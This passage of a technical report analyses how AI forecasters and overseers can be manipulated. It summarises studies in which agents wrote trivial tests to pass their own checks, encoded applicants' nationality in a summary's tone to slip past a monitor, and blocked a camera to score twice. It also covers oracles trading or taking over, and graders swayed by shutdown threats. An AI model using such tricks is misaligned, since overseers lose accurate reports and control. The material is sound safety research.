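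Armstrong also suggests shutting an oracle down without reward if a takeover looks imminent. To strengthen the deterrent, the oracle could earn its reward over the year, with early months counting far more than late ones, and lose all of it in a shutdown. If each month counts half as much as the one before, an AI that takes over after six months controls only about 1.5% of the total reward, so a shutdown risk above that level would outweigh the most the AI could offer the oracle. But the operators have to notice the takeover in time, and a reward weighted so heavily towards the early months teaches the oracle little about the later ones.

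Armstrong's last proposal is an oracle whose reasoning leads it to refuse deals. It first supposes that it, and any system that reasons as it does, gives a fixed default answer, such as a blank. It then predicts how everyone else would respond and chooses its own best answer with those responses held fixed. Under that supposition, another oracle has no reason to offer it a deal and so gives an honest forecast, to which the first oracle's best reply is also honest.

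This rule makes the oracle less accurate. In the profit example, A supposes that its own answer is blank, predicts that B will forecast 6, and answers 7.8. B's best reply to 7.8 is 8.88, so if the draw hides A's forecast, the firm makes 9.53 and A is wrong by 1.73. The oracle must also recognize when a rival is only pretending to be committed to a harmful answer. Armstrong adds that an AI reasoning this way does badly in ordinary cooperation, so it would have reason to replace itself with one that reasons differently. The designers would therefore have to prevent training from removing the rule.

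Nobody knows how to put such a rule into a model. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle open to acausal trade can answer every training question exactly as a causal one would, so we can't distinguish the two by their training scores.

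## How an agent can act on the forecaster

Even if nobody in the outside world reads an agent's answer, something has to score it, and unless the scoring is simple arithmetic, the scorer has to read what the agent wrote. For example, a forecaster who judges a plan for the bakery reads the plan. If clever wording makes the forecast more favourable, the agent has a control incentive over the forecaster, even when its output reaches no one else.

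### Approval in place of later rewards

MONA, the training method of Farquhar and colleagues, makes this remaining incentive easy to study because it removes most of the others. At each step, a MONA agent maximises only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where sᵢ is the state of the world at step i, aᵢ is the action, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Take the bakery's oven, with one month as a step. rᴵ is −6,000 and an accurate rᴬ is 11,000, so the adviser earns 5,000 for suggesting the oven. All of the foresight comes from the overseer.

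Under the paper's theorem, this agent keeps a control incentive over the approval but not over anything later in the task. The proof follows the chains of arrows from the action, which affects the present state and, through it, both rᴵ and rᴬ. The agent therefore also has a control incentive over the state and the immediate reward. Later states lead only to later rewards, which the MONA objective omits.

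Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone, such as covering a sensor and then breaking the rule that the sensor checks. The theorem removes the incentive to prepare hacks of this kind. It does not remove the incentive to win undeserved approval with a single action, such as a flattering reply or a misleading paragraph. The hope is that people notice one-step tricks more easily than multi-step ones.

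### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods gave the agent the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward was the share of tests the program passed. Over ten training runs, ordinary agents learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Asked to sort a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA agents earned less reward during training but did better on hidden, high-quality tests.

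Filan asked Lindner why a MONA agent would avoid writing easy tests, since they are correct and should earn full marks at the first step. Lindner answered that the grading model was told to check correctness but probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, and that the team never tried rewarding correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that MONA removes the gain from planting easy tests. The grader's unspecified preference for thorough tests probably steered the agent towards good ones.

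The second setting involved loan applications. The agent rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A monitoring model penalised any mention of nationality. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while checking whether income exceeded expenses gave the right decision 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

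Ordinary agents scored above that limit over five training runs, and the monitor almost never objected. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, the agents' scores fell sharply, so nationality was driving the decisions. The agents had passed the information on through the tone of the summary, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. MONA agents scored close to the limit, and swapping the nationality made no difference to them. In one run the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but ordinary agents still hid the applicant's nationality. The experimenters suspect that the model's earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality.

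The third setting was a small grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it sees a box go in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with a box and then scores twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the published data for the neural network version and found that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so. This is good evidence that MONA changes what the agent gains by cheating, since this agent already knew how to cheat. But the approval in these runs was close to ideal, because the experimenters computed it from a policy that already did the task as intended.

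### When a frozen model supplied the forecast

Farquhar and colleagues got the most important result for counterfactual evaluation by changing the loan task. They gave the summary to a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, let it make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval, instead of asking a model whether the summary looked good.

Multi-step hacking returned even though the agent still optimised only one step and could not have developed a private code with the frozen model, which had never learned from it. The agent learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. The frozen model responded to the tone, so nationality again affected the decisions.

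The arrows now run from the summary to the frozen model's decision, and from there to the approval. MONA had removed the agent's own later decision from the reward, and the experimenters had put another reader, the frozen model, in its place. The agent can still learn what a frozen reader responds to, and this is probably easier when the reader never changes.

A further measurement suggests that the reader needs no preparation. Farquhar and colleagues took summaries that ordinary agents wrote at different stages of training and gave them to a frozen model. Early on, the frozen model did nearly as well with the summaries as the agent itself did, so slanted prose was enough at that stage. Later, the agent moved to a code that it could read better than the frozen model could.

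The same weakness affects any scheme that asks what an uninfluenced overseer would say about the agent's latest output. An accountant who has never dealt with the adviser is free of its past influence but still has to read today's proposal. The experimental result comes from one artificial task in which nationality predicted the answer perfectly, which gave the agent about as strong an incentive as an experiment can create. It shows that this kind of influence is possible, but gives little evidence of how often an agent would use it when the gain is smaller.

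### Where approval should come from, and what it costs

This result is one reason why Farquhar and colleagues recommend judging plans by foresight and not by outcome. They set out a range of options, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Gives no credit to plans the overseer could not carry out |
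| Overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Gives credit only where the overseer can see why the action helps |
| Overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting the trick behind it |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick unawares |
| Agent finishes the task in a simulation | Any trick that works in the simulation earns approval |
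| Overseer waits for the real outcome | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option often to be the right one. The frozen loan model is an example of the fourth.

Even the safer options involve a person making a forecast. Filan raised an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. In Filan's example, an AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves people pleasantly woozy. The overseer imagines taking it, notices that they would approve of the result, and approves now. Training then pushes the AI towards stronger versions without the AI having to plan anything.

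Filan thought the danger lies in partial understanding, as when the overseer notices the company's profits but not its sketchy conduct. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward gives no credit for it, and one who foresees both the reward and how it comes about will disapprove. Lindner thought a person imagining what will happen was unlikely to foresee the reward but not how it comes about. Filan replied that this could happen if the plan hands the work to another optimiser, such as a company or a program, because the overseer may know that the optimiser will hit its target without knowing how.

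Filan's case seems stronger for the forecasters in this report. A forecaster trained to predict profit learns which plans make money, but its training doesn't require it to learn why, so it is likely to end up with the partial understanding that Filan described.

Relying only on what the overseer can appreciate also lowers performance. A perfect forecast would avoid this loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the approval is instead based on the value of an expert's way of doing the task, the agent earns at least as much as the expert, so MONA can beat imitation. But it will usually earn less than ordinary training, which maximises the measured reward directly. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer's approval would probably not have taught it.

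Filan disputed the example, noting that Lee thought hard about the move and that commentators quickly found it reasonable. Some other moves that Go programs introduced make sense to people only after they have played out about ten more moves. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass its teacher, which would directly measure the performance lost by training on approval. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems. They thought it would be most useful where outcome measures are imperfect and nobody can reliably judge the steps the agent takes.

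Heath's results suggest that performance could fall sharply when the approval has to be learned. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether behaviour in the camera game was intended or hacked, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with ideal approval. These were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that mostly fails has few chances to cheat. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how hard it is to learn an overseer's approval than about whether doing so is safe.

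### Errors in the correction become rewards

Calculating what an uninfluenced overseer would have said protects the forecast only if the calculation is right. In the earlier example, the overseer's rating was u + 0.5 × persuasion, where u was 3.4. Suppose the designer's model puts the effect at 0.3 instead of 0.5. The reward is then

u + 0.5 × persuasion − 0.3 × persuasion = u + 0.2 × persuasion

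and the agent gains by pushing harder:

| Persuasion | Overseer's rating | Reward after the correction | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The correction removed 60% of the incentive but left its direction unchanged. If the designer had used 0.7, the reward would have fallen by 0.2 for each unit, and the agent would have done best to send no letter, even one containing a warning the overseer needed.

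A consistent error does more damage than a random one, because the agent can benefit from it every time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes this point about language models that grade code. In one case the model gave a package 4 out of 5 for robustness, praising its conventional style, and a human expert gave it 1. The model's errors were consistently lenient, so an optimiser can exploit them.

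An agent that chooses among many outputs can gain reward from errors that cancel out on average. Suppose the correction is right on average, but its error varies randomly from letter to letter with a standard deviation of 0.2. An agent that considers 10 letters for the same plan and sends the one with the highest reward gains about 0.3 points from the errors. With 1,000 letters it gains about 0.65, and with a million nearly 1. A designer who tested the correction on a few dozen ordinary letters would find no bias. But the agent's letters are a selected sample, and the selection becomes more severe as the agent gets better at searching.

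Real training searches less thoroughly than this, because it can strengthen only behaviour the model already shows occasionally. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems with other language models as its only graders. Each grader sometimes accepted answers that contained no mathematics. How often the model produced each kind of empty answer, and how often the grader accepted it, were measured before the main training. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the grader, it first settled on the kind with the highest product of these two rates. The grader's acceptance rate alone predicted this kind in only 6 of the 12.

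Suppose the model gives 256 answers per training step. A flaw that it produces 2% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step. One that it produces 0.5% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of the time earns about one, so training reinforces the first more, even though the grader catches it more often. In some runs, the flaw that the grader accepted more often took over later.

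The experimenters had planted the empty answers in earlier training because the model hardly ever produced them unprompted, and without planting they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. Their work is strong evidence about which flaw a model learns to exploit first in training, but weaker evidence about how soon it would find one by itself. It also suggests that capability matters because a more capable agent can produce a wider range of outputs, and so can exploit more of the forecaster's flaws.

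### A counterfactual that nobody can check

Rubi and Johannes worry that training may favour an easily predicted counterfactual, since forecasts of it score better. For the company that is equally likely to make 0 or 12, the best forecast, 6, scores −36 on average under the rule −(F − o)². Now suppose a learned model supplies the profit the company would have made if nobody had read the forecast. If the model always gives 6, the same forecast scores 0. If it always gives 2, a forecast of 2 also scores 0.

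The score is therefore higher when the imagined world varies less, whether or not that world is accurate. Training will drift towards such a world if it can change the imagined world as well as the forecast. This could happen if the same network produces both, or if the designer tries several counterfactual models and keeps the one under which the forecasts score best. A separate model, fitted to real records and then fixed, won't drift this way, though it may be wrong from the start. Even a few real erasures would expose the problem, because observers would see the company make 0 or 12.

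*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured what happens when a system's score has no outside check, though it did not use a counterfactual. One language model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on its own verdicts. Over training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct according to a hidden answer key stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, the gap between the two shares did not grow, so the model's judging of its own answers was responsible for the growth.

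Accuracy was low by design, because the model had to answer without working through the problem. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share that were correct can't be larger than the share that were wrong. When the model could reason step by step, it got 76–88% right and the gap shrank to around 0.1. An agent therefore has less to gain from misleading its judge on a task it can do well. But agents can't do the long-range forecasts for which people want counterfactual evaluation that well, and there is no hidden answer key for a world that never happens.

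### Graders that models already mislead

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training a model on human feedback raised the share of its answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test where the model acted as a shopping assistant, it also used more empty rhetoric, evasive wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. This agrees with the results for the shopping chatbots of Liang and colleagues, whose ratings rose while customers did worse.

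People also struggle to judge an AI's conduct from its own account. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read text from 29 matched pairs of sessions and tried to tell whether the AI had followed its instructions about how to work. Their agreement with one another was slight (0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 compliant answers. The task was hard by design, and failing to recognise honest work is a different mistake from believing a false claim. But a forecaster that can't tell honest work from a false claim of it gives the agent no reason to do the work honestly.

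Some evidence points the other way. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied models that fake compliance with harmful requests by giving answers that look dangerous but don't work, which confuses the graders in safety tests. Across six published versions of models, those with preference training faked no more often than those without it. Faking did seem to increase with size among the models that reason before answering. Six versions are too few to rule out an effect of training, and misleading answers may have more than one cause.

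### Protecting the forecaster

A stronger forecaster may only partly solve this problem. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 software changes written by AI agents, of which 55 passed the usual tests but were wrong. More effort helped. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model at any setting accepted fewer. For 32 of the 55, though, the original request may not have required the behaviour on which the change was judged wrong, so the reviewers' true failure rate could be lower. Nobody had optimised these changes to fool the reviewers, whereas an agent in training would effectively do so.

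A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts how well it resists exploitation by a model trained against it. Lyu and colleagues compared two graders that were right 97.9% and 93.3% of the time. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate grader in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. Zhou found that larger judges and judges from other companies also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A panel of three judges still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

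Changing the procedure did work in Zhou's experiment. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%, even though the other answer was still in view. The method is limited by the judge's own ability, because a judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. A forecaster could likewise estimate the oven's costs and extra sales from the bakery's accounts before reading the adviser's figures. This helps less with plans that the forecaster could not have assessed alone, which is where an adviser is most useful.

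Smaller steps limit how much the agent can do before somebody judges it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can still evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. In a version of the camera game where blocking the view took more boxes, agents could plan further ahead without cheating. Steps can therefore be longer when the trick is more complicated, but outside a game nobody knows how complicated the simplest trick is. Smaller steps also don't strictly guarantee that an agent won't hack, because it may set up a hack by accident if the set-up also earns approval. Their paper includes a small decision problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91. Smaller steps would not have helped with the frozen loan model, since the slanted summary was a single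 step.

Limiting what the scorer reads is easy and sometimes effective. *Context Over Content* (2026) had three models judge the same answers with and without a sentence stating that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model under test. With the sentence, detection of unsafe content fell by up to 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%, and the judges' written reasoning never mentioned it. A designer can leave such a sentence out, but slant inside the answer is harder to remove. In the loan task, a fixed form with boxes for income and expenses would have left much less room for tone than free text did, provided the agent could not choose which boxes to fill in. But the form would exclude any useful information its designer had not thought to ask for.

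The remaining option is to find and repair the forecaster's flaws before the agent exploits them. *ARES* (2026) describes such a procedure for reward models. A language model acting as judge looks for weaknesses, the developers repair the reward model, and the final agent trains on the repaired version, never on the judge. The judge's labels are decent, since human annotators agreed with it on every sampled answer it had labeled safe and on 96% of those it had labeled unsafe. But the repaired model stays fixed while the agent trains, so the agent can still find flaws that remain. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a rule and trained again, the model being trained found another in all four runs.

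They did predict the new flaw in three of those four runs, and the prediction needed only about 5% as many samples as a training run. This is a good reason to test the grader against the particular agent it will face, and to repeat the test after each repair. The method covers only flaws that somebody has already listed, and the tester has to know which verdicts are wrong. An answer key is enough for a maths problem, but to check a forecast of a bakery's profit under a new plan, the owner has to carry out the plan and wait a year.

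## What is lost when influence is removed

One slow way to check a forecast about a plan is to carry out the plan, but somebody has to read it first. Erasure prevents this, because a plan nobody reads is never carried out and so has no results to score. A designer can still check an unread forecast of Saturday's rain.

### Why unread plans all earn the same

Armstrong and O'Rourke begin with the extreme case of an oracle that always shuts down before anyone sees its answer. It has no reason to manipulate people or to tell them anything useful. Occasionally erasing an answer and scoring it gives the oracle a reason to make useful forecasts, but not useful plans.

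Suppose the adviser's reward is the bakery's profit for the year, V, and it receives the reward only if the draw erases its plan, a:

R′ = I_E · V

In the erased cases nobody has read the plan, so it can't change the year:

E(V | E, a) = E(V | E) for every plan a

and therefore

average reward = P(E) × E(V | E)

The adviser's expected reward doesn't depend on its plan. If the bakery makes £40,000 in a year without advice and the draw erases one plan in a hundred, the adviser's average reward is 400 whether it proposes buying an oven, proposes giving all the bread away or submits a blank page.

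A forecast avoids this problem because its score, S(F, o), compares the answer o with the outcome F, so the oracle's answer can change the score without changing the outcome. Asking the adviser to attach a profit forecast to its plan doesn't help, because the bakery will make £40,000 if the plan isn't used, which makes £40,000 the best forecast whatever the plan says.

### Carrying out the plan when the answer is erased

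Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to carry out the action in question even when the oracle's answer is erased. Their example is the question of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is useful only if, whenever the draw erases it, doctors test the treatment and the scoring system receives the result. The doctors have to commit to the trial before the oracle answers. The oracle then scores best by giving the chance that the treatment works if tried, which is what the doctors want to know when they can read the answer.

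The doctors have to run these trials without seeing the forecast. Suppose they ask about 1,000 treatments, 900 of which don't work, and the draw erases 1% of the answers. They must run ten trials, and about nine will test a treatment that fails. With accurate forecasts, they could have avoided most of those nine. If they skip trials that look hopeless or cost too much, the oracle never gets a score on treatments of that kind, and its forecasts about them are extrapolation.

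The method also needs the doctors to have chosen the treatment themselves. It breaks down if the agent writes the plan:

```
treatment chosen by doctors:   forecast → score ← result of the trial
plan written by the adviser:   plan → what people do → result → score
```

In the lower row, the adviser can again earn more by steering the result. If a machine carries out the plan without anyone reading it, the adviser gains by postponing all maintenance to month thirteen, and nobody has checked for anything worse. If a person reads the plan to carry it out, the adviser can use it to persuade that person.

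So the owner has to list the plans and ask the oracle to forecast each one. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can check only the forecast for the action actually taken, which can make some actions more valuable than others to the forecaster. Suppose plan A is equally likely to make 0 or 12, and plan B always makes 5. The owner follows the plan with the higher forecast and scores that forecast by −(F − o)², where F is the forecast and o is the outcome. Honest forecasts are 6 for A and 5 for B, so the owner picks A and the forecaster scores −36. If the forecaster instead says 4 for A and 5 for B, the owner picks B and the forecaster scores 0, the best possible score. The forecaster does better by steering the owner to the worse plan because its outcome is easier to predict.

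Choosing between the plans by coin toss removes the incentive to misreport, because honest forecasts then average −18 and the forecasts of 4 and 5 average −20. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) characterises the decision procedures that make honest forecasts of every action the best policy. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) summarises this literature as showing that a strict incentive to be honest about every action requires giving every action some chance of being chosen.

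In the erased cases, the owner must pick a plan at random from the list and live with the result for a year. With 20 plans and 1% of cases erased, each plan gets tried about once in 2,000 questions. Nobody would list a plan that might burn down the street, so the oracle is never scored on the plans where a wrong forecast would do the most harm.

Some recommendations avoid these problems. Della Penna describes scoring a recommended action by what it would have been worth given some later fact, whether or not anyone followed the recommendation. Suppose the bakery can run its Saturday stall outdoors, making £800 if it is dry and losing £100 if it rains, or indoors, making £300 either way. Once Saturday's weather is known, these payoffs give the value of a recommendation even if the owner never read it. With a 30% chance of rain, the adviser does best by recommending outdoors (£530 on average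 against £300). With a 60% chance, it does best by recommending indoors (£300 against £260). But the owner has to know the payoffs beforehand, and the weather must not depend on the advice. The method doesn't work for the oven because the payoff is what the owner is asking about.

### Warnings

Some forecasts are valuable because people act on them and so make them false. Suppose a bridge has a 30% chance of collapsing this year if the council leaves it alone and a 1% chance if the council repairs it, and the council repairs any bridge with a forecast above 5%. If the oracle publishes a forecast above 5%, the council repairs the bridge and the true chance is 1%. If it publishes 5% or less, the council does nothing and the true chance is 30%, so no published forecast can be right. A counterfactual oracle gives 30%, which is the number the council needs, so in this respect erasure suits warnings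 well.

Out of 10,000 such warnings, a 1% chance of erasure hides 100, and about 30 of those bridges collapse. Repairs would have reduced that to about one. The council could send inspectors to every bridge whose forecast is erased. If they catch and repair two bridges in three, collapses fall to about 11, but the oracle's best forecast also falls to 11%, because it now includes the effect of the inspections. Any safety measure in the erased cases changes what the forecast means in all the others. Here the change is harmless because 11% still triggers a repair, but if inspectors caught and repaired nine bridges in ten, the forecast would fall to about 4% and the council would stop repairing bridges that need it.

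The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. A correct forecast of an unavoidable earthquake scores the same as a correct forecast of a bridge failure that a few new bolts could have prevented. People still have to ask about the bridge and work out that it needs bolts.

### Cutting only some of the paths

Erasure cuts every path by which an answer can affect the outcome, including the useful ones. If losing those is the problem, the obvious thing to try is cutting fewer paths.

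Della Penna's proposal covers people or AI systems paid for advice. The advice may influence the client's decision as much as the client likes, but an adviser's report must not influence the record that sets that adviser's pay. For example, if a firm asks for help moving its software to a new system, the report can influence which plan the firm adopts, while hidden tests and later audits determine the payment.

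The paper shows that the separation doesn't have to be perfect. Let L be the range of the possible payment and ε the largest amount by which the scoring record's probabilities differ from those of a record the adviser did not influence. The advantage of honest advice over any given lie then shrinks by at most 2Lε. If payments run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, honest advice is sure to stay ahead only if its original advantage is more than 0.1. Half of this margin covers the adviser's own effect on the record, and the other half covers pandering to a bias the evaluator already had. Larger payments don't help, because they increase the advantage and the loss by the same factor.

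This result is useful to anyone who already has a record the adviser can't affect, but it doesn't supply such a record for plans. If the firm always follows the advice and sees only the results of the plan it followed, the record depends on the advice. Della Penna refers the reader to the remedies for that problem, such as choosing at random.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* cuts the paths that run through a chosen variable. It calls a variable delicate if it is hard to say what value the variable ought to have and easy to do harm by deliberately steering it. A user's political beliefs are an example. The agent's reward for an action a is then

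U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the course the delicate variable would have taken if the agent had done some default action ā instead. Everything else in the world responds to what the agent really does.

In the paper's toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 10 times less than the short one, 1 instead of 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent's reward is calculated as though the person were still blocking the short path, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. When the experimenters made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short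 path. Its average score after subtracting 11 for each push was still 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. Its reward gives it no incentive to help the person out of the water.

The paper also reports a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people grow more interested in whatever they see. The experimenters treated interests as delicate but let the recommender influence users' loyalty to the service. They tried three estimates of how interests would have developed on their own: simulating a recommender that chose at random, assuming that each user's favourite topic grew slightly, and freezing interests at their starting point. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one speeds up the drift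 by showing people the same topics more often.

For tasks longer than one step, usually no experiment can measure these rewards. The first article the recommender shows affects both the user's loyalty, which should count, and the user's interests, which should not, and both affect later clicks. Measuring only the permitted effect would require the same user to have both seen and not seen the article. Real erasures can't provide such a case, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

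If the owner's opinions are the delicate variable, the adviser's plan can't affect the bakery, because it does so only by changing her mind. With her opinions held at what they would have been without the plan, she never buys the oven, and every plan again earns the same. To get anything useful out of the adviser, somebody has to split her change of mind into a part that counts and a part that doesn't. The objective can use that split precisely, but it doesn't supply it. The earlier rating formula, u + 0.5 × persuasion, came with the split already made. A real covering letter might truthfully tell her that the bakery across the road ordered the same oven last week, which bears on next year's sales but also plays on an old rivalry. The paper lists the choice of what is delicate among its unsolved problems and calls it an ethical one. It also says that drawing the causal diagram is hard when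 it is unclear how to divide up reality.

### When the preferences that judge the agent can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whether a better objective could do without that line. They extend the usual model of reinforcement learning by adding θ, the state of mind of the person the agent serves. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world. Each θ has its own reward function, so an event that is good by the person's current preferences can be bad by their later ones. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best by all the preferences the person could come to have.

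Their main example is Bob, who starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories. At each step the agent can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Sceptical Bob scores the content at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores the next piece at +100, but he becomes a sceptic again if the agent stops. An agent that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them gets −100 + 100 = 0 for two steps of conspiracy content and 100 for three. If the interaction lasts three steps or more, its best policy is therefore to show him conspiracy content at every step.

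Even if Bob's first score was too mild and should have been −1,000, the content would only take longer to become worthwhile, about a dozen steps. Sceptical Bob could raise his objection to offset any number of steps, but the believer could then raise his enthusiasm, and Carroll and colleagues note that this escalation has no limit.

The paper defines influence relative to a baseline of natural change, which is how a person's preferences would have developed if the agent had always done nothing. An agent influences Bob if it changes the probabilities of that development. The paper then compares eight objectives, and two more examples help to tell them apart. In one, Derek longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The agent could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. In the other, a reader enjoys clickbait at first but then becomes disillusioned with everything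 the recommender offers. The table gives the best policy under each objective.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Turns him into a believer | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The person's at the end | Turns him into a believer | Pushes him into poetry | News |
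| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had without the agent | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, if the agent leaves their natural development unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | The person's at that moment, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
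| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Real-time reward lets the agent turn a critical judge into an easily pleased one, even though the person living through a moment seems the natural one to judge it. Final reward is worse for Bob because it ignores his first objection, so changing his mind benefits the agent within a single step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or hidden something from them.

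Under initial reward, the agent gains nothing by replacing the judge, so it leaves sceptical Bob alone. But if Bob is a believer when the agent first learns his preferences, the agent keeps him believing and restores his belief if he starts to doubt. The method fails differently for Derek, because a life in poetry is a success by his initial ambition. The agent therefore makes him a poet and keeps him writing even though he scores each day at −10.

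Natural-shift reward is the closest of the eight to counterfactual evaluation, and Carroll and colleagues name *Path-Specific Objectives* as a similar proposal. It judges outcomes by the preferences people would have developed without the agent's influence, so it doesn't hold them to their current ones. This doesn't help Derek, because without that influence he would never have become a poet and would have kept his ambition, and he would have approved of a life that the real Derek can't stand. Natural-shift reward also gives the agent no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

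The constrained objective allows only policies that leave the person's natural development unchanged, and in most of the examples the only such policy is to do nothing. Myopic reward looks one step ahead, like MONA, so it avoids schemes that take many steps, but it doesn't prevent clickbait, which earns its reward within one step. It also tends to make the agent less capable, as MONA does. The privileged objective works if the designer picks the right set of preferences, but if the designer picks Derek's ambition, Derek ends up an unhappy poet.

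Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD, the last of the eight, to avoid these choices. A policy qualifies only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the qualifying policies, the agent must choose one that can't be improved by one set of preferences without being made worse by another. Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer disagree about everything, so the agent does nothing. It does act in the example of Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always falls one short of his target. The agent frightens him into aiming for three, so that he drinks two. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, which seems right. It means that even the most cautious objective on the list can favour influencing someone through fear.

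The table makes the two objectives that never misbehave in it look better than they are. In every column, both do what an inactive agent would do, since this recommender shows news by default. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit influence people wouldn't want or are too averse to risk to be practical. Their examples are tiny and they chose the scores themselves, so the comparison proves that each failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would. It also doesn't cover every possible objective.

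Another of their arguments is more general. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it has, she is full of energy and wants to be nudged even on days when she is tired. Her example has the same structure and scores as Bob's. Any objective that looks only at structure and scores must treat them alike, so if it protects Bob from indoctrination, it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. Most people would want to distinguish the two cases, although some would say the trainer should leave her alone. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the model.

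### Corrections that the baseline world would not produce

The same ambiguity affects instructions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant that follows her initial preferences refuses. One that follows her later preferences orders the burger, but it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health is an easier way to satisfy her than encouraging her to eat well. Nobody can tell from the request alone whether Alice changed her mind on her own or because of the assistant's influence.

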